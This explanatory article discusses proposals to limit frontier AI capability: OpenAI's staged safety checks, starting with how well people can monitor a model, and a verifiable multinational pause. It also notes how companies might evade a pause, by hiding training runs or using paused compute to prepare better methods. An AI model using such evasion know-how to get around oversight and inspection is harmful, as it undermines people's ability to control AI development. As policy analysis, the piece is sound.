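On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how far AI's abilities may exceed people's. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not specified the first limit or what evidence developers would need to pass it, so the proposal could turn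 out strict or very permissive.

### A pause that others can verify

Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that in June OpenAI also called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown. Such a pause would need several companies in different countries to stop under the same conditions and to agree in advance on what starts it, what ends it and who settles disputes.

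The hardest part of a pause is verifying that companies have stopped. Anthropic notes that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and that AI uses general-purpose equipment. A company that secretly continued could gain the lead. Countries have verified arms agreements before, but they took decades to build the trust and inspection systems. Field considers it possible to verify that a company has stopped a training run, but says that the equipment doesn't yet exist at the necessary scale and that research on it is underfunded.

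The strongest argument against a pause is that it could put the least careful developers in the lead and so make everyone less safe. A pause would also delay medical and scientific benefits, and possibly defences against AI that is already in use. These are good reasons not to rely on one company pausing alone, which Anthropic thinks would change who leads without giving society a way to decide what should happen next. They are weaker reasons against developing now the tools to verify a pause, because governments could do that without deciding whether to use them.

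An agreement would also have to cover what companies may do with their chips during a pause. If it banned only the largest training runs, companies could use that computing power to run more AI researchers or experiment on smaller models, and then resume with better methods. Banning all AI research would prevent this but would also stop safety work. A more practical agreement might reserve the computing power for safety research and serving existing customers. Inspectors would then have to check what the chips were doing as well as whether they were running.
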